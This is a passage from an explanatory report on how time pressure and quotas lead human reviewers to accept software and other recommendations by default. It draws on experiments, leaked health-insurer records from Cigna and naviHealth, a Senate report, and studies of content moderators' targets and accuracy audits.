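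The first experiment, with 159 people, found a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and participants agreed with bad advice 56% of the time with timers and 51% without. The researchers noticed that people who had worked against the timers kept up the faster pace after the timers disappeared. Lipsky expected habits formed under pressure to persist similarly, though this experiment covers only a few minutes.

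Participants who accepted a lot of bad advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. In the second experiment, the half of participants who accepted the least bad advice did better than the software or unaided people, even with timers. The other half did no better than the software when hurried. An office's average detection rate could hide a similar split between reviewers.

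### More time where the software is likely to be wrong

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 online workers to predict whether school students would pass a class. They told participants that the software advising them was 85% accurate, but in the test it was right in 21 of 36 cases. In eight of the 15 wrong cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction so that participants would have a fair chance of noticing the error. Each person had 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per case in different parts of the test.

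Participants accepted 52% of the reversed predictions when they had ten seconds and 33% when they had 25 seconds. The size of this effect is uncertain because each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit.

On the other 28 cases, participants agreed with the software about 90% of the time at every time limit. The software was also wrong in seven of these cases, so the extra time seems to have helped people catch planted errors but few of the natural ones. The planted errors were probably easier to catch because they came from cases that the software had originally judged correctly. More time may likewise do little to help a claims reviewer if the software errs on cases that people also find hard.

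Participants could not move on until the time ran out, so they gained nothing by accepting a prediction quickly. The effect therefore came from having too little time to think.

In a second experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether it helps to spend more time on cases where the software is unsure. They gave the software less information than the participants, so that people could correct some of its errors. One group had 25 seconds per case when the software's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Other groups had 17.5 seconds for every case, or a random mix of 10 and 25 seconds.

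All these groups were right about 61% of the time overall. The next table covers only the cases where the software was both unsure and wrong.

| Group | Time for these cases | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| Advice, same limit for every case | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| Advice, more time when the software was unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| The same, and told that the software was unsure | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

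The groups in the first and third rows both had 25 seconds, so comparing them separates the effect of trust from the effect of time. Those who saw wrong advice did far worse. Adding 7.5 seconds to the limit made almost no difference by itself. Most of the harm in this experiment therefore came from trusting the software too much, perhaps because the researchers had overstated its accuracy.

Giving people more time without explaining why may also have made them less likely to agree with the software when it was confident. The group with the extra time agreed with it in 84% of those cases, compared with 88% under the constant limit. The researchers suggest that long limits on the doubtful cases made the software look worse than it was.

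### Pathologists with ten seconds

Most of these studies used online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the others.

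In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to describe the same experiment, explains that the researchers first calculated a minimum of about seven seconds to enter an answer. After people complained, the researchers raised the limit to ten seconds, the average time of the fastest person in a trial run. The image blurred once three-quarters of the time had passed, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

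For some genetic tests, a sample needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 560 decisions with AI, participants abandoned a correct first answer to side with a wrong AI estimate 38 times: 19 times in the 280 decisions with the countdown and 19 times in the 280 without it. In another 29 decisions, correct advice led them to fix a mistake.

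Time pressure did increase a finer measure of reliance, which is 0 if a person ignores the AI's estimate and 1 if they adopt it completely. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. When participants gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, their new estimates were also further from the truth, by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

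The equal counts of 19 do not establish that participants accepted wrong advice at the same rate with and without time pressure. The researchers divided the counts by all decisions, including those in which the AI was right or the first answer was already wrong, so the resulting 7% is not the share of wrong advice that participants accepted. Time pressure made the unaided estimates less accurate. If it left participants with fewer correct first answers to abandon, the same count would mean that they abandoned them for wrong advice more often.

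The study also had no group that made both estimates without AI. People often give a slightly different answer when they judge the same image two weeks later, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway. The countdown may also have made these random changes larger, which could have raised the reliance measure.

As in the alien experiment, the advice helped overall. Without AI, estimates were off by an average of 13.6 points with no countdown and 15.3 with one. With AI, the average errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reported on the same 28 people earlier, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

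### Why a time limit sometimes reduces reliance

In some experiments, people in a hurry use advice less. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time to study a case before giving a first answer from the time to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of having longer to study the case depended on the task.

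Swaroop and colleagues offer an explanation for the opposite result in their own experiment. In their account, people start from the first answer they have and adjust it with effort, so when time is short they stop adjusting sooner and stay closer to that answer. In the alien experiment the first answer was usually the software's, whereas Cao's participants started from their own. Most reviewers see the recommendation as soon as they open a case, so their work is more like the alien experiment.

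The explanation does not fit every result. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw advice that was wrong half the time, and answered again. They earned 50 cents for each correct final answer, but in one part of the experiment only if they finished within 30 seconds.

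Some participants also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT, which could produce a plausible argument for either answer. In this group, the time limit made people worse at telling good advice from bad. They were less likely to correct a wrong answer after good advice and less likely to keep a correct answer after bad advice. A tendency to stick with their first answers could explain only the first result.

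One possible reason is that hurried participants skimmed the explanations and judged them by how convincing they sounded. Participants took an average of 20 seconds in the timed part of the experiment and 30 in the untimed part, although the limit was long enough for them to keep their usual pace. A limit can therefore make people rush even when they could meet it comfortably. An employer may not be able to prove a quota harmless by showing that the average case takes less time than the quota allows.

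Advice also takes time to read and check. A hurried reviewer can easily follow a red or green label, which can be read at a glance, but may not read a paragraph of reasons. One reviewer could then ignore the advice, while another could accept its conclusion without knowing the reasons.

The choice of measure can make a study's results look contradictory. In a luggage-screening experiment, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray image, with help from a reliable or an unreliable aid. Rosbach and colleagues cite the study as evidence that time pressure reduced reliance. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, cite it because participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. Both can be true, because people may follow an aid less often overall and still accept many of its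 mistakes.

Salatino and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in which participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. Participants given 12 seconds detected fewer of the system's errors than those given 25.

Salatino and colleagues asked 36 Belgian military cadets and officers to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with 15 or 4 seconds for each decision. They found no effect of the time limit on how often participants attacked. Participants felt slightly less responsible under the shorter limit, with an average rating of 70.8 compared with 73.3 on a scale from −100 to 100. Working with AI reduced the rating more, from 75.2 to 69.1. A reviewer who feels less responsible may check less, but this experiment did not test that.

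### Paying people for each case

Of these experiments, the one in *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) is most like working under a quota. It paid people for each customer they served and tested how they used an algorithm's advice when customers were waiting. Roughly 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan news release *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

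Participants saw how each simulated customer had rated four jokes, then recommended one of eight others. According to Snyder and colleagues' instructions for the busiest sessions, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average, and participants could see the queue on the screen. Participants earned money for each customer they served, with more for a joke the customer liked and a bonus for a short wait. They earned nothing for customers still in the queue when a five-minute round ended.

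People followed the algorithm more when the queue was busier and when the algorithm was better. In busy sessions with the better algorithm, they increasingly accepted its choice by default and worked especially fast in the later rounds. People with the better algorithm made better recommendations than people without one, so their growing reliance was probably sensible. Those with the worse algorithm made slightly poorer recommendations than people without one.

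However, an earlier version of the study, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, reported that participants generally used the algorithm very little, even though using it improved their results. In most conditions, having an algorithm did not make people faster, because many still spent time deciding whether to follow it. An employer who sets a quota assuming that software saves time may therefore give reviewers too little time for the job.

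People can like a joke more or less, so the study measured how much customers liked the recommendations, not how often participants accepted right or wrong advice. It also combined two kinds of pressure, because a longer queue gave participants less time per customer and let them earn more by hurrying.

None of these experiments penalized participants for overriding the advice. In the joke experiment, choosing a different joke took a click, as did choosing the algorithm's. In one part of their study, Haduong and Smith deducted 80 cents for a wrong answer, whether or not the participant had followed the advice.

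### What short experiments leave out

The online studies of aliens, students and hotel reviews took most people less than 40 minutes. Over months, reviewers might learn which kinds of recommendation tend to be wrong and use their time better. They might also see so few errors that they stop checking. In the alien and student experiments, the software's recommendation was wrong or second-best in about 40% of cases, so participants had more reason to check it than reviewers who use accurate software. Default approval may therefore be more common at work than in these studies.

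Participants in these experiments could lose at most a bonus for being slow, and in several studies they could exceed the time limit without losing anything. Fear of dismissal would probably make reviewers hurry more, although fear of being blamed for mistakes might slow them down. The experiments also didn't include the patients, tenants or users affected by a wrong decision, or complaints that might reopen a case.

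The queue of joke customers disappeared every five minutes, whereas a real backlog carries over to the next day. A lasting backlog may lead some reviewers to pace themselves, as Lipsky expected, and others to hurry because someone has been waiting for weeks.

Participants also did not have to write reasons for rejecting advice, so the experiments mostly measure the effect of having less time to read and think. They cannot show how much having to justify rejections would add to that effect.

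## Leaked records: speed targets inside health insurers

Debby Day, who worked for Cigna from 2005 to 2022, could have lost her job for being slow, unlike the participants in those experiments. She was a medical director, a doctor who decides whether an insurer will pay for treatment. Cigna's nurses could approve requests themselves, but they passed a case to a medical director if they recommended denying it or were unsure. Many states require a doctor to make the final decision to deny. Because the recommendations came from nurses and not from software, her case is evidence about accepting recommendations by default under a speed target, but not about automation bias.

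Rucker and Armstrong, reporting for the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, examined Cigna's dashboards for January and February 2022. These monthly tables showed how many cases each medical director had handled, and Cigna shared them with more than 70 medical directors. Each type of case had a handle time: four minutes for a prior authorisation (a request to approve treatment in advance), two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision.

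### How Cigna scored its doctors

Each doctor on the dashboard also had a percentage score. Cigna would not explain how it calculated the score, so the reporters tried a formula:

score = (cases × minutes allotted per case) / minutes worked

The formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors, and came within two percentage points for all but one of the rest.

In October 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, slightly below the median, and warned that it could dismiss her if she failed. This target is less strict than the four-minute figure suggests. At four minutes per case, a doctor with a score of 100% would decide 120 prior authorisations in an eight-hour day. Day would have to decide 84, which leaves about 5.7 minutes for each, or five minutes if the eight hours include an hour of meetings.

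Doctors got no more credit for a difficult file than for an easy one of the same type. A doctor who spent half an hour on one prior authorisation would then have to decide roughly 14 others in four minutes each to get back to 70%.

Cigna said that a handle time was the average its doctors took, but Day and other former Cigna doctors understood it as the maximum. Cigna also said that the score measured how much of their time doctors spent on medical judgment instead of meetings or training. The formula partly fits that description, because multiplying cases by average minutes gives an estimate of the time spent on cases. But some doctors scored above 100%, which is impossible for a share of working time. The score also fell when doctors took longer on each case, so a doctor who reviewed files all day at eight minutes each would score 50%.

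Cigna told the reporters that their copy of the dashboard was inaccurate but would not say how. Errors in the copy are unlikely to explain why one formula fitted nearly every doctor.

Cigna first said that it did not use the dashboard to evaluate individuals, and later that managers might consult it if a doctor's figures were far from their peers'. In a 2019 email, Day's boss told her that transaction volume was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna denied that it tied pay to denials or handle times. That statement doesn't strictly contradict the email, but a doctor working fixed hours can raise volume only by deciding faster.

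Day repeatedly asked her managers how they measured quality. She said she and others wanted to know how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but that nobody would tell them. Cigna may have checked quality in ways she did not see. If it did not, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts faster but less careful decisions.

### "Click and close"

Day and another former medical director said that people at Cigna called the fastest way to decide a case "click and close", which meant that the doctor pasted in the denial wording the nurse had prepared and moved on. The second doctor, who asked not to be named, said that "sometimes you just have to accept the nurse" when there was too much work. Cigna replied that it did not know the term, would not tolerate the practice and expected an independent review of every case.

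Day gave examples of errors that a click and close would have missed. One nurse had entered a mother's name as the patient when a newborn needed tests for epilepsy. Another recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck for a patient who had injured a hip. In an appeal that reached her, Cigna had refused a test for a patient with toenail fungus because it thought the patient had a sexually transmitted disease. A doctor could find these errors only by comparing the nurse's summary with the file. Day's examples do not show how common such errors were.

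Cigna also argued that hurried doctors would have no reason to deny claims. A spokesperson wrote that it would be "far quicker to approve all claims", because a denial requires a closer look at the clinical data, a letter, and sometimes a second review or a call to the patient's doctor. Both former medical directors said that denying claims was quicker.

These accounts may describe different things, since Cigna compared an approval with a careful denial, while the doctors compared it with a denial that a nurse had already written. Like Cigna's comparison, Newman's argument about appeal judges left out careless agreement. Nurses had already approved the straightforward requests, so approving a case that reached Day often meant rejecting a nurse's written reasoning.

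A careless denial may not have been faster than a careless approval, since a doctor could presumably click either without reading. But only a doctor who denied without reading could point to the nurse's reasons on file. Comparing how long doctors took to approve and to deny cases that nurses had marked for denial would test Cigna's claim, but the reporters describe only one handle time for each type of task.

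Day was in a dispute with Cigna, which called her a disgruntled former employee. People with complaints are more likely to talk to reporters, so her experience may not be typical. But the reporters found the other former doctors without her help, and the emails and dashboards predate the story. The dashboards cover only two months, more than a year after Cigna put her on the plan, and do not show which decisions were wrong.

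Software had a larger role elsewhere at Cigna. Doctors there used a system called PxDx, which ProPublica had reported on earlier, to reject certain claims in bulk.

### The same pace at another company

Cigna also owns EviCore, which reviews requests for more than 100 insurers. Gail Miller, a specialist in high-risk pregnancies who joined EviCore in 2018, told ProPublica that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes. She often reviewed requests outside her specialty and left after nine months. Her account matches the four-minute figure on Cigna's dashboard, but it is one person's recollection of a target.

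EviCore uses an algorithm, which some insiders call "the dial", to estimate each request's chance of approval and approve those above a threshold. The algorithm cannot deny requests, and those below the threshold go to nurses and doctors. Five former employees said that EviCore could adjust the threshold. Raising it from 75% to 95% would send more requests to these reviewers and therefore produce more denials. The company said that it used algorithms only to speed up approvals. Even if that is true, the threshold still determines how many patients' requests go to a hurried reviewer.

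Four minutes per case may not be normal for the industry. According to ProPublica, a witness in a case involving Aetna testified that one medical director could rule on 10,000 cases a year, or one every 12 minutes over 2,000 working hours. A Cigna doctor who handled only prior authorisations and scored 70% would decide 21,000 a year. Court testimony is harder to take out of context than a leaked table, because the other side can question the witness, but the Aetna figure may cover a different mix of cases.

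### A target for agreement

Another insurer set a target for how closely staff followed an algorithm. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to the public health insurance that covers older Americans. Its program, nH Predict, predicts how many days a patient will need in a nursing home by comparing the patient with similar people in a database of six million. Case managers run the program, follow the patient's progress, and either ask for more days or recommend ending payment. A company doctor makes the final decision.

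Ross and Herman (2023), in a series for the health news outlet STAT, reported on internal documents that set a target for these case managers. In 2022 they had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 within 1%. The limit applied to the patients' combined days, so if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay no more than 101.

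One case manager had 27 patients at a time, including a man with a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, about 50 stays would end each month, totaling 850 predicted days. A 1% limit allows 8.5 extra days, enough to give one patient another week. The old 3% limit allowed three or four such extensions. To grant more, the case manager would need other patients to leave before their predicted dates.

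The change may have been less severe than it looks, because the 2023 document counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. If a patient's health got worse and they went back to hospital on day 5 of a predicted 17, the 12 unused days would be freed for other patients and could help the case manager meet the target.

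Reviewers with a speed target can disagree as often as they like if they do it quickly, while an agreement target limits how often they can disagree, however much time they have. Doubling the time per case would have let a Cigna doctor check more files. It might have helped a naviHealth case manager find more patients who needed extra days, but it would not have raised the number of extensions allowed under the target. The case manager could read the whole file, conclude that the patient needed another week and still recommend ending payment to stay within the target. This is also default approval, because the check could not have changed the outcome.

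NaviHealth's case managers were also short of time. The case manager with 27 patients had recently had 40, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly. NaviHealth dismissed Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, in 2023. She said the reasons included missing the length-of-stay target and filing documents late, which she blamed on her caseload. It is therefore unclear whether naviHealth would have dismissed her for missing the target alone.

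### What the 1% was for

A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target rested on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors would look into the reasons if a case manager missed it. The difference between a company-wide figure and a personal one matters because lengths of stay vary by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that predictions are right on average but individual stays differ from them with a standard deviation of eight days. Over 20,000 stays, the total would typically be off by only a third of 1%, so a 1% limit would be a reasonable check on the algorithm. Over one case manager's 50 stays, the total would typically be off by nearly 7%, and chance alone would put that person over the limit in about 44% of months.

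The leaked documents support the former employees' claim that there was a 1% target. One document listed it among an individual case manager's goals for 2023, and a presentation gave monthly results against it. The evidence that managers punished people for missing the target comes from the former employees' accounts.

UnitedHealth's main defence is that the algorithm does not decide coverage and that doctors make every denial under Medicare's criteria. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a naviHealth spokesperson said that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". UnitedHealth may be right about who signs the denial, but the case managers who prepared the file for that doctor had a target based on the prediction. Ross and Herman reported that naviHealth told the case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted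 date.

Some of the doctors may not have checked much either. In 2021, staff complained that a doctor kept rejecting their recommendations to continue care, including for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor answered that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The doctor overrode colleagues but agreed with the software, so a count of overrides would depend on whose recommendation the company recorded. NaviHealth said that it was unaware of the complaints and that it trained its doctors to read every document.

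Patients' cases are weaker evidence. KFF Health News described an 87-year-old man whose insurer tried to stop paying after 16 days, exactly as naviHealth had predicted. The insurer agreed to pay just before his third appeal. Another patient lost her appeal before a judge, although her medical team thought she was not ready to go home. But an accurate prediction would also match many discharge dates, and reporters usually hear from patients who dispute a decision. Several former employees said the algorithm was useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

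### The Senate report

In October 2024, the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, which drew on records that the insurers themselves had supplied. Its Democratic majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. The table shows how often UnitedHealthcare initially denied requests for care in a facility after a hospital stay.

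| Year | All such facilities | Nursing facilities only |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| 2021 | 16.3% | 7.3% |
| 2022 | 22.7% | 12.6% |

Over the same period, the company's denial rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%. The rate for nursing facilities had already almost tripled by 2020, before naviHealth took over these requests during 2021, so naviHealth cannot account for the whole increase.

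In addition, the figures count refusals to admit patients, while the leaked 3% and 1% limits governed how long patients stayed after admission. A 2022 company presentation said that case managers used nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm made admission decisions.

Two parts of the report should not count as separate confirmation of STAT's stories. The statement that reviewers had goals for following the algorithm cites Ross and Herman, who wrote those stories. The patient who was predicted to need 16.6 days and lost coverage on day 17 appears to be the woman in their first article. Her insurer was a Wisconsin company that used naviHealth, and her stay was in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth.

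Minutes of an April 2021 meeting show that a UnitedHealthcare committee heard about tests of a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. The tests had produced "faster handle times" and more denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If so, review became faster and more accurate. But a tool that directs reviewers to reasons for refusing could also speed up review and increase denials without improving accuracy. Only an independent recheck of the extra denials could show which happened.

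CVS managers expected the division that handled Medicare Advantage to get 16% more requests for advance approval in 2019, and they planned to cut the clinical team from 242 people to 220. Without automation, each reviewer would have had about 28% more cases. Software would have had to take over roughly 22% of requests just to keep each reviewer's workload the same.

A 2022 email exchange at CVS is more ambiguous. An employee listed the share of cases sent to doctors as a measure to work on. In reply, the employee's boss linked success in cutting unnecessary referrals to how often doctors denied the cases they received. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations thought this could add to the pressure on doctors to deny cases. The denial rate could also be a sensible test of the earlier screening, since a doctor who approves most referrals is probably seeing cases that a nurse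 could have approved.

The choice of figures sometimes favours the report's argument. According to the report, Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat the most seriously ill patients, rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the hospitals' cost. But Humana had relaxed its rules during the pandemic, and the 2022 rate was only 7% higher than in 2019. Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) described the report as part of a pattern of Democratic scrutiny of these insurers. That scrutiny has since become bipartisan. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, announced that he and a Republican colleague had asked the same three companies for more records.

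### Records still in dispute

Patients have sued both Cigna and UnitedHealth, and the UnitedHealth case could reveal documents missing from the leaks. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, Riebel, Asp and colleagues (2026) told the court in January 2026 that UnitedHealth had refused to hand over records of naviHealth staff being disciplined for missing performance expectations. UnitedHealth had agreed to supply the performance measures for doctors who decide nursing-facility claims, but not those for the case managers who work with the algorithm. It objected that the disciplinary records were irrelevant, privileged and confidential, and repeated that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The filing gives the patients' side of the dispute. The disciplinary records could show whether naviHealth punished case managers who extended stays but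 otherwise did their work on time.

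## Interviews and observation: content moderators

Content moderators decide whether posts stay on social media, often in 20 seconds or less. For *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India at length and watched some of them work over a shared screen. The moderators reviewed posts from several continents that an algorithm or users had flagged. They usually reviewed 1,500 items a shift, with an accuracy target of at least 95%.

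One moderator, who checked text and images, used software that highlighted suspect words in yellow. Moderators are supposed to judge each highlighted word in context, because a word that is abusive in one message may be a joke in another. Chatterjee and colleagues watched her delete the highlighted words without considering the context, approving the software's flags by default.

It is less clear that the quota was the cause. The researchers blame tight deadlines, and the University of Queensland adds that moderators rely on such tools because an independent assessment takes longer. But this moderator's supervisor had told her to make sure none of the yellow words remained on the profile. Like the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides, she might have done the same even with an hour for each profile. The quota may still explain why the supervisor gave that instruction.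 The software can also make checking harder, because it often separates a post from the conversation around it.

The moderators also shortened the platforms' long rulebooks into personal lists of dos and don'ts, much like the simple categories Lipsky described. Such a list works well for obvious violations but leaves out most of the exceptions. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that decisions were "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven", meaning that moderators looked for an answer that seemed reasonable, which might differ from a colleague's.

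### Removing, demoting and skipping

Another moderator, who reviewed audio for an Indian platform, could remove a post or end a live stream in two steps. Demoting a post, which leaves it online but makes it less visible, took four steps. She told Chatterjee and colleagues that she "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time". She skipped items flagged for demotion, so impersonations and similar posts often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. According to the University of Queensland, moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove problematic posts than to demote them.

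Demoting a post takes two more steps than removing it, which matters when a moderator has 19 seconds per post. If each step takes two seconds and 100 posts in a shift deserve demotion, demoting them all takes 400 seconds longer than removing them, which is enough time to review about 21 more posts.

Removing a post that should have been demoted harms the person who wrote it, while skipping it leaves everyone else exposed to it. If the software proposed demotion, a moderator who does either has not approved the proposal, because removal overrides it and skipping makes no decision. An override rate would count the hasty removal as a sign of independent judgment and leave out the skipped post. Time pressure therefore pushes moderators towards the quickest action on the screen, which is agreeing with the software only if the designers have made it so.

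Skipping also passes difficult posts to someone else, who may be just as short of time. Some employers don't allow it. The Aapti Institute, a research group, consulted more than 35 specialists on data work and moderation, one of whom described moderators who could not skip anything in their queue. Under that rule, the audio moderator would have had to choose between a slow demotion and a quick removal. A moderator whose software proposed removal could accept the proposal, so a ban on skipping may lead moderators to approve by default some decisions they would otherwise have skipped.

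### TikTok's moderators

For *Unveiling*, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed 11 current and former TikTok moderators and other safety staff in London. They said their target was first 1,000 videos a day and later 172 an hour, or one every 21 seconds. They had to watch each video to the end and mostly played it at double speed. At that speed, a one-minute video takes 30 seconds, which exceeds the 21 seconds allowed before the moderator has decided anything, so moderators have to make up the time on shorter videos. The workers also said they had one minute to check which guideline applied. The full minute is the time allowed for almost three videos.

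Wootton-Cane, in *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out*, quotes a moderator who at one point had to watch 1,200 videos a day. Seven hours at 172 videos an hour comes to 1,204, so the two accounts are consistent, although they may describe different teams or periods.

The London workers needed an accuracy score above 90%, and a lower score meant lower pay. A former moderator whom Gebrekidan calls Julius said that three scores in a row below 90% led to a performance improvement plan, which he regarded as a way of getting rid of people. He also said that a colleague who did 0.2% better might get a bonus that he did not. When workers are ranked like this, they can't know in advance how fast they need to work. *Behind the "For You"* (Lúcio, 2026), an anonymous account by a moderator with four years' experience at TikTok's parent company and its contractors,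 also describes relentless measurement and constant competition among colleagues.

TikTok also measured a "utilisation rate". Moderators told Wootton-Cane that it penalised them if they did not move the mouse or touch the screen within a fixed time, whatever they were watching. Under such a measure, a moderator who stops to think about a difficult video would look less busy than one who clicks through the queue.

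These accounts come from people in a dispute with their employer. A branch of the Communication Workers Union supported Gebrekidan's research while it was seeking recognition at TikTok, and two of the moderators in Wootton-Cane's article were threatening legal action over redundancies. TikTok called their claims baseless, but its published reply was about the redundancies, not the targets. Separate accounts describe similar targets and rankings, so the general picture is probably right.

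The moderators' accounts provide much weaker evidence of default approval. Some moderators noticed the software's mistakes. One said that a gun-detection model also flagged people making a gun shape with their fingers, and that another model mistook stains on a wall for blood. He evidently had enough time to recognise those errors, which are visible at a glance. Mistakes that depend on a joke or on the history between two users take longer to recognise, and none of the accounts shows how often moderators caught them.

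### How a platform's targets reach the moderator

Most moderators work for outsourcing companies. Sarah T. Roberts, an American scholar of information work, documented this arrangement in *Behind the Screen* (2019), a book based on interviews with moderators. Jacobin's review of the book, *The Internet's Invisible Cleanup Crew* (2019), calls their work "digital piecework". *Who moderates my social media?* (Ahmad, 2023) quotes Roberts's own description of the work as "rote, repetitive, quota-driven, queue based".

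Ahmad went to India in 2019 to find out how the targets pass from one company to the next. She interviewed 35 people, including nine moderators and six managers at outsourcing companies. She later published further analysis with Martin Krzywdzinski in *Moderating in Obscurity* (2022). The platform and the contractor sign a service level agreement, which sets measurable standards such as how many items the contractor will review and how quickly. The platform writes the moderation rules and supplies or approves the software. The contractor hires and pays the moderators and gives each one a monthly target that depends on the type of content and the size of the team.

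Moderators who missed their targets first received a formal warning. The contractor then moved them to simpler work, and eventually dismissed them with one to three months' notice, during which they did not receive their usual wages. The platforms took no part in conflicts between moderators and contractors. A platform can therefore truthfully say it has never disciplined a moderator for being slow, even if its contract leaves the contractor little choice but to do so.

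Some moderators in Ahmad's study could delete posts and ban users. Others could only tag a post with the rule it seemed to break. In some teams, a more senior reviewer then made the final decision, so the tag served as a recommendation. If the moderator copied the tag from the software and the reviewer accepts it without looking, neither has checked the post.

Dwoskin's *Inside Facebook, moderators are waging a quiet battle* reports that by 2019 Facebook had told its contractors not to press moderators to meet quotas. But moderators in Austin, Texas, said that constant measurement of their accuracy was as stressful as a quota. A Facebook spokeswoman said that balancing reviewers' well-being, quality and productivity was "very challenging" at the company's scale. In *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers*, a 2019 message to staff, Facebook vice president Osofsky promised that the company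 would keep setting and enforcing standards for contractors.

A moderator can also have an informal target. For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona. A moderator he calls Miguel had no quota, but he reviewed up to 400 posts a day, and managers asked him to explain any drop into the 200s.

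Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week, a light workload by Indian standards. The moderators whom Chatterjee and colleagues studied made as many in a shift. In Hyderabad, contract workers who checked Facebook and Instagram for nudity viewed 2,000 posts on a busy day, or one every 14 seconds, according to The Star's *Some Facebook content reviewers in India complain of low pay, high pressure* (2019). Nudity may be quicker to judge than the threats, jokes and videos in Miguel's queue, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

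Moderators also have to look up the rules within the time allowed. In Phoenix, they worked from a longer, internal version of Facebook's public community standards and a 15,000-word supplement called "Known Questions", and they received further guidance almost daily. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction appeared at the top of their feed. With more time, they might have found the current one.

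### What the accuracy score measures

Auditing moderators' decisions should make careless approval risky. Facebook told its contractors to put accuracy above every other measure. Miguel was a Cognizant moderator in Phoenix, and each week Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of his decisions, about 4% of the total. Another Cognizant employee reviewed them, and Facebook staff rechecked some of that employee's decisions. The accuracy score was based on how often they all agreed. A moderator who correctly removed a post but chose the wrong reason lost a point. The target was 95%, and the Phoenix site scored about 92%.

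With 50 audited decisions, three disagreements lower the score to 94%. Even a moderator who agreed with the auditors 97% of the time in the long run would miss the target about one week in five by chance. At another Cognizant site, in Tampa, Florida, the target was 98%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019). That target allows only one disagreement in a sample of 50.

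"Accuracy is only judged by agreement," Miguel told Newton. If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious advertisement for heroin, the decision would count as correct.

This can make a careless moderator look better than a careful one. Suppose software proposes decisions on 100 posts and gets ten wrong. The auditor sees the same proposals, is also in a hurry, and corrects only three of the ten. One moderator accepts every proposal, and another checks every post and is always right.

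| | Accepts everything | Checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the auditor where the software was right (90 posts) | 90 | 90 |
| Agrees where the auditor corrected the software (3 posts) | 0 | 3 |
| Agrees where the auditor missed the error (7 posts) | 7 | 0 |
| Accuracy score | 97% | 93% |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 100 |

The careless moderator meets a 95% target that the careful one misses. Under these assumptions, accepting all of the software's decisions earns the higher score whenever auditors catch fewer than half of its errors. If auditors catch eight out of ten, the careful moderator scores 98% and the careless one 92%, so the audit works as intended. The audit's value therefore depends on whether auditors have the time and independence to find errors, and this is not clear from the published accounts.

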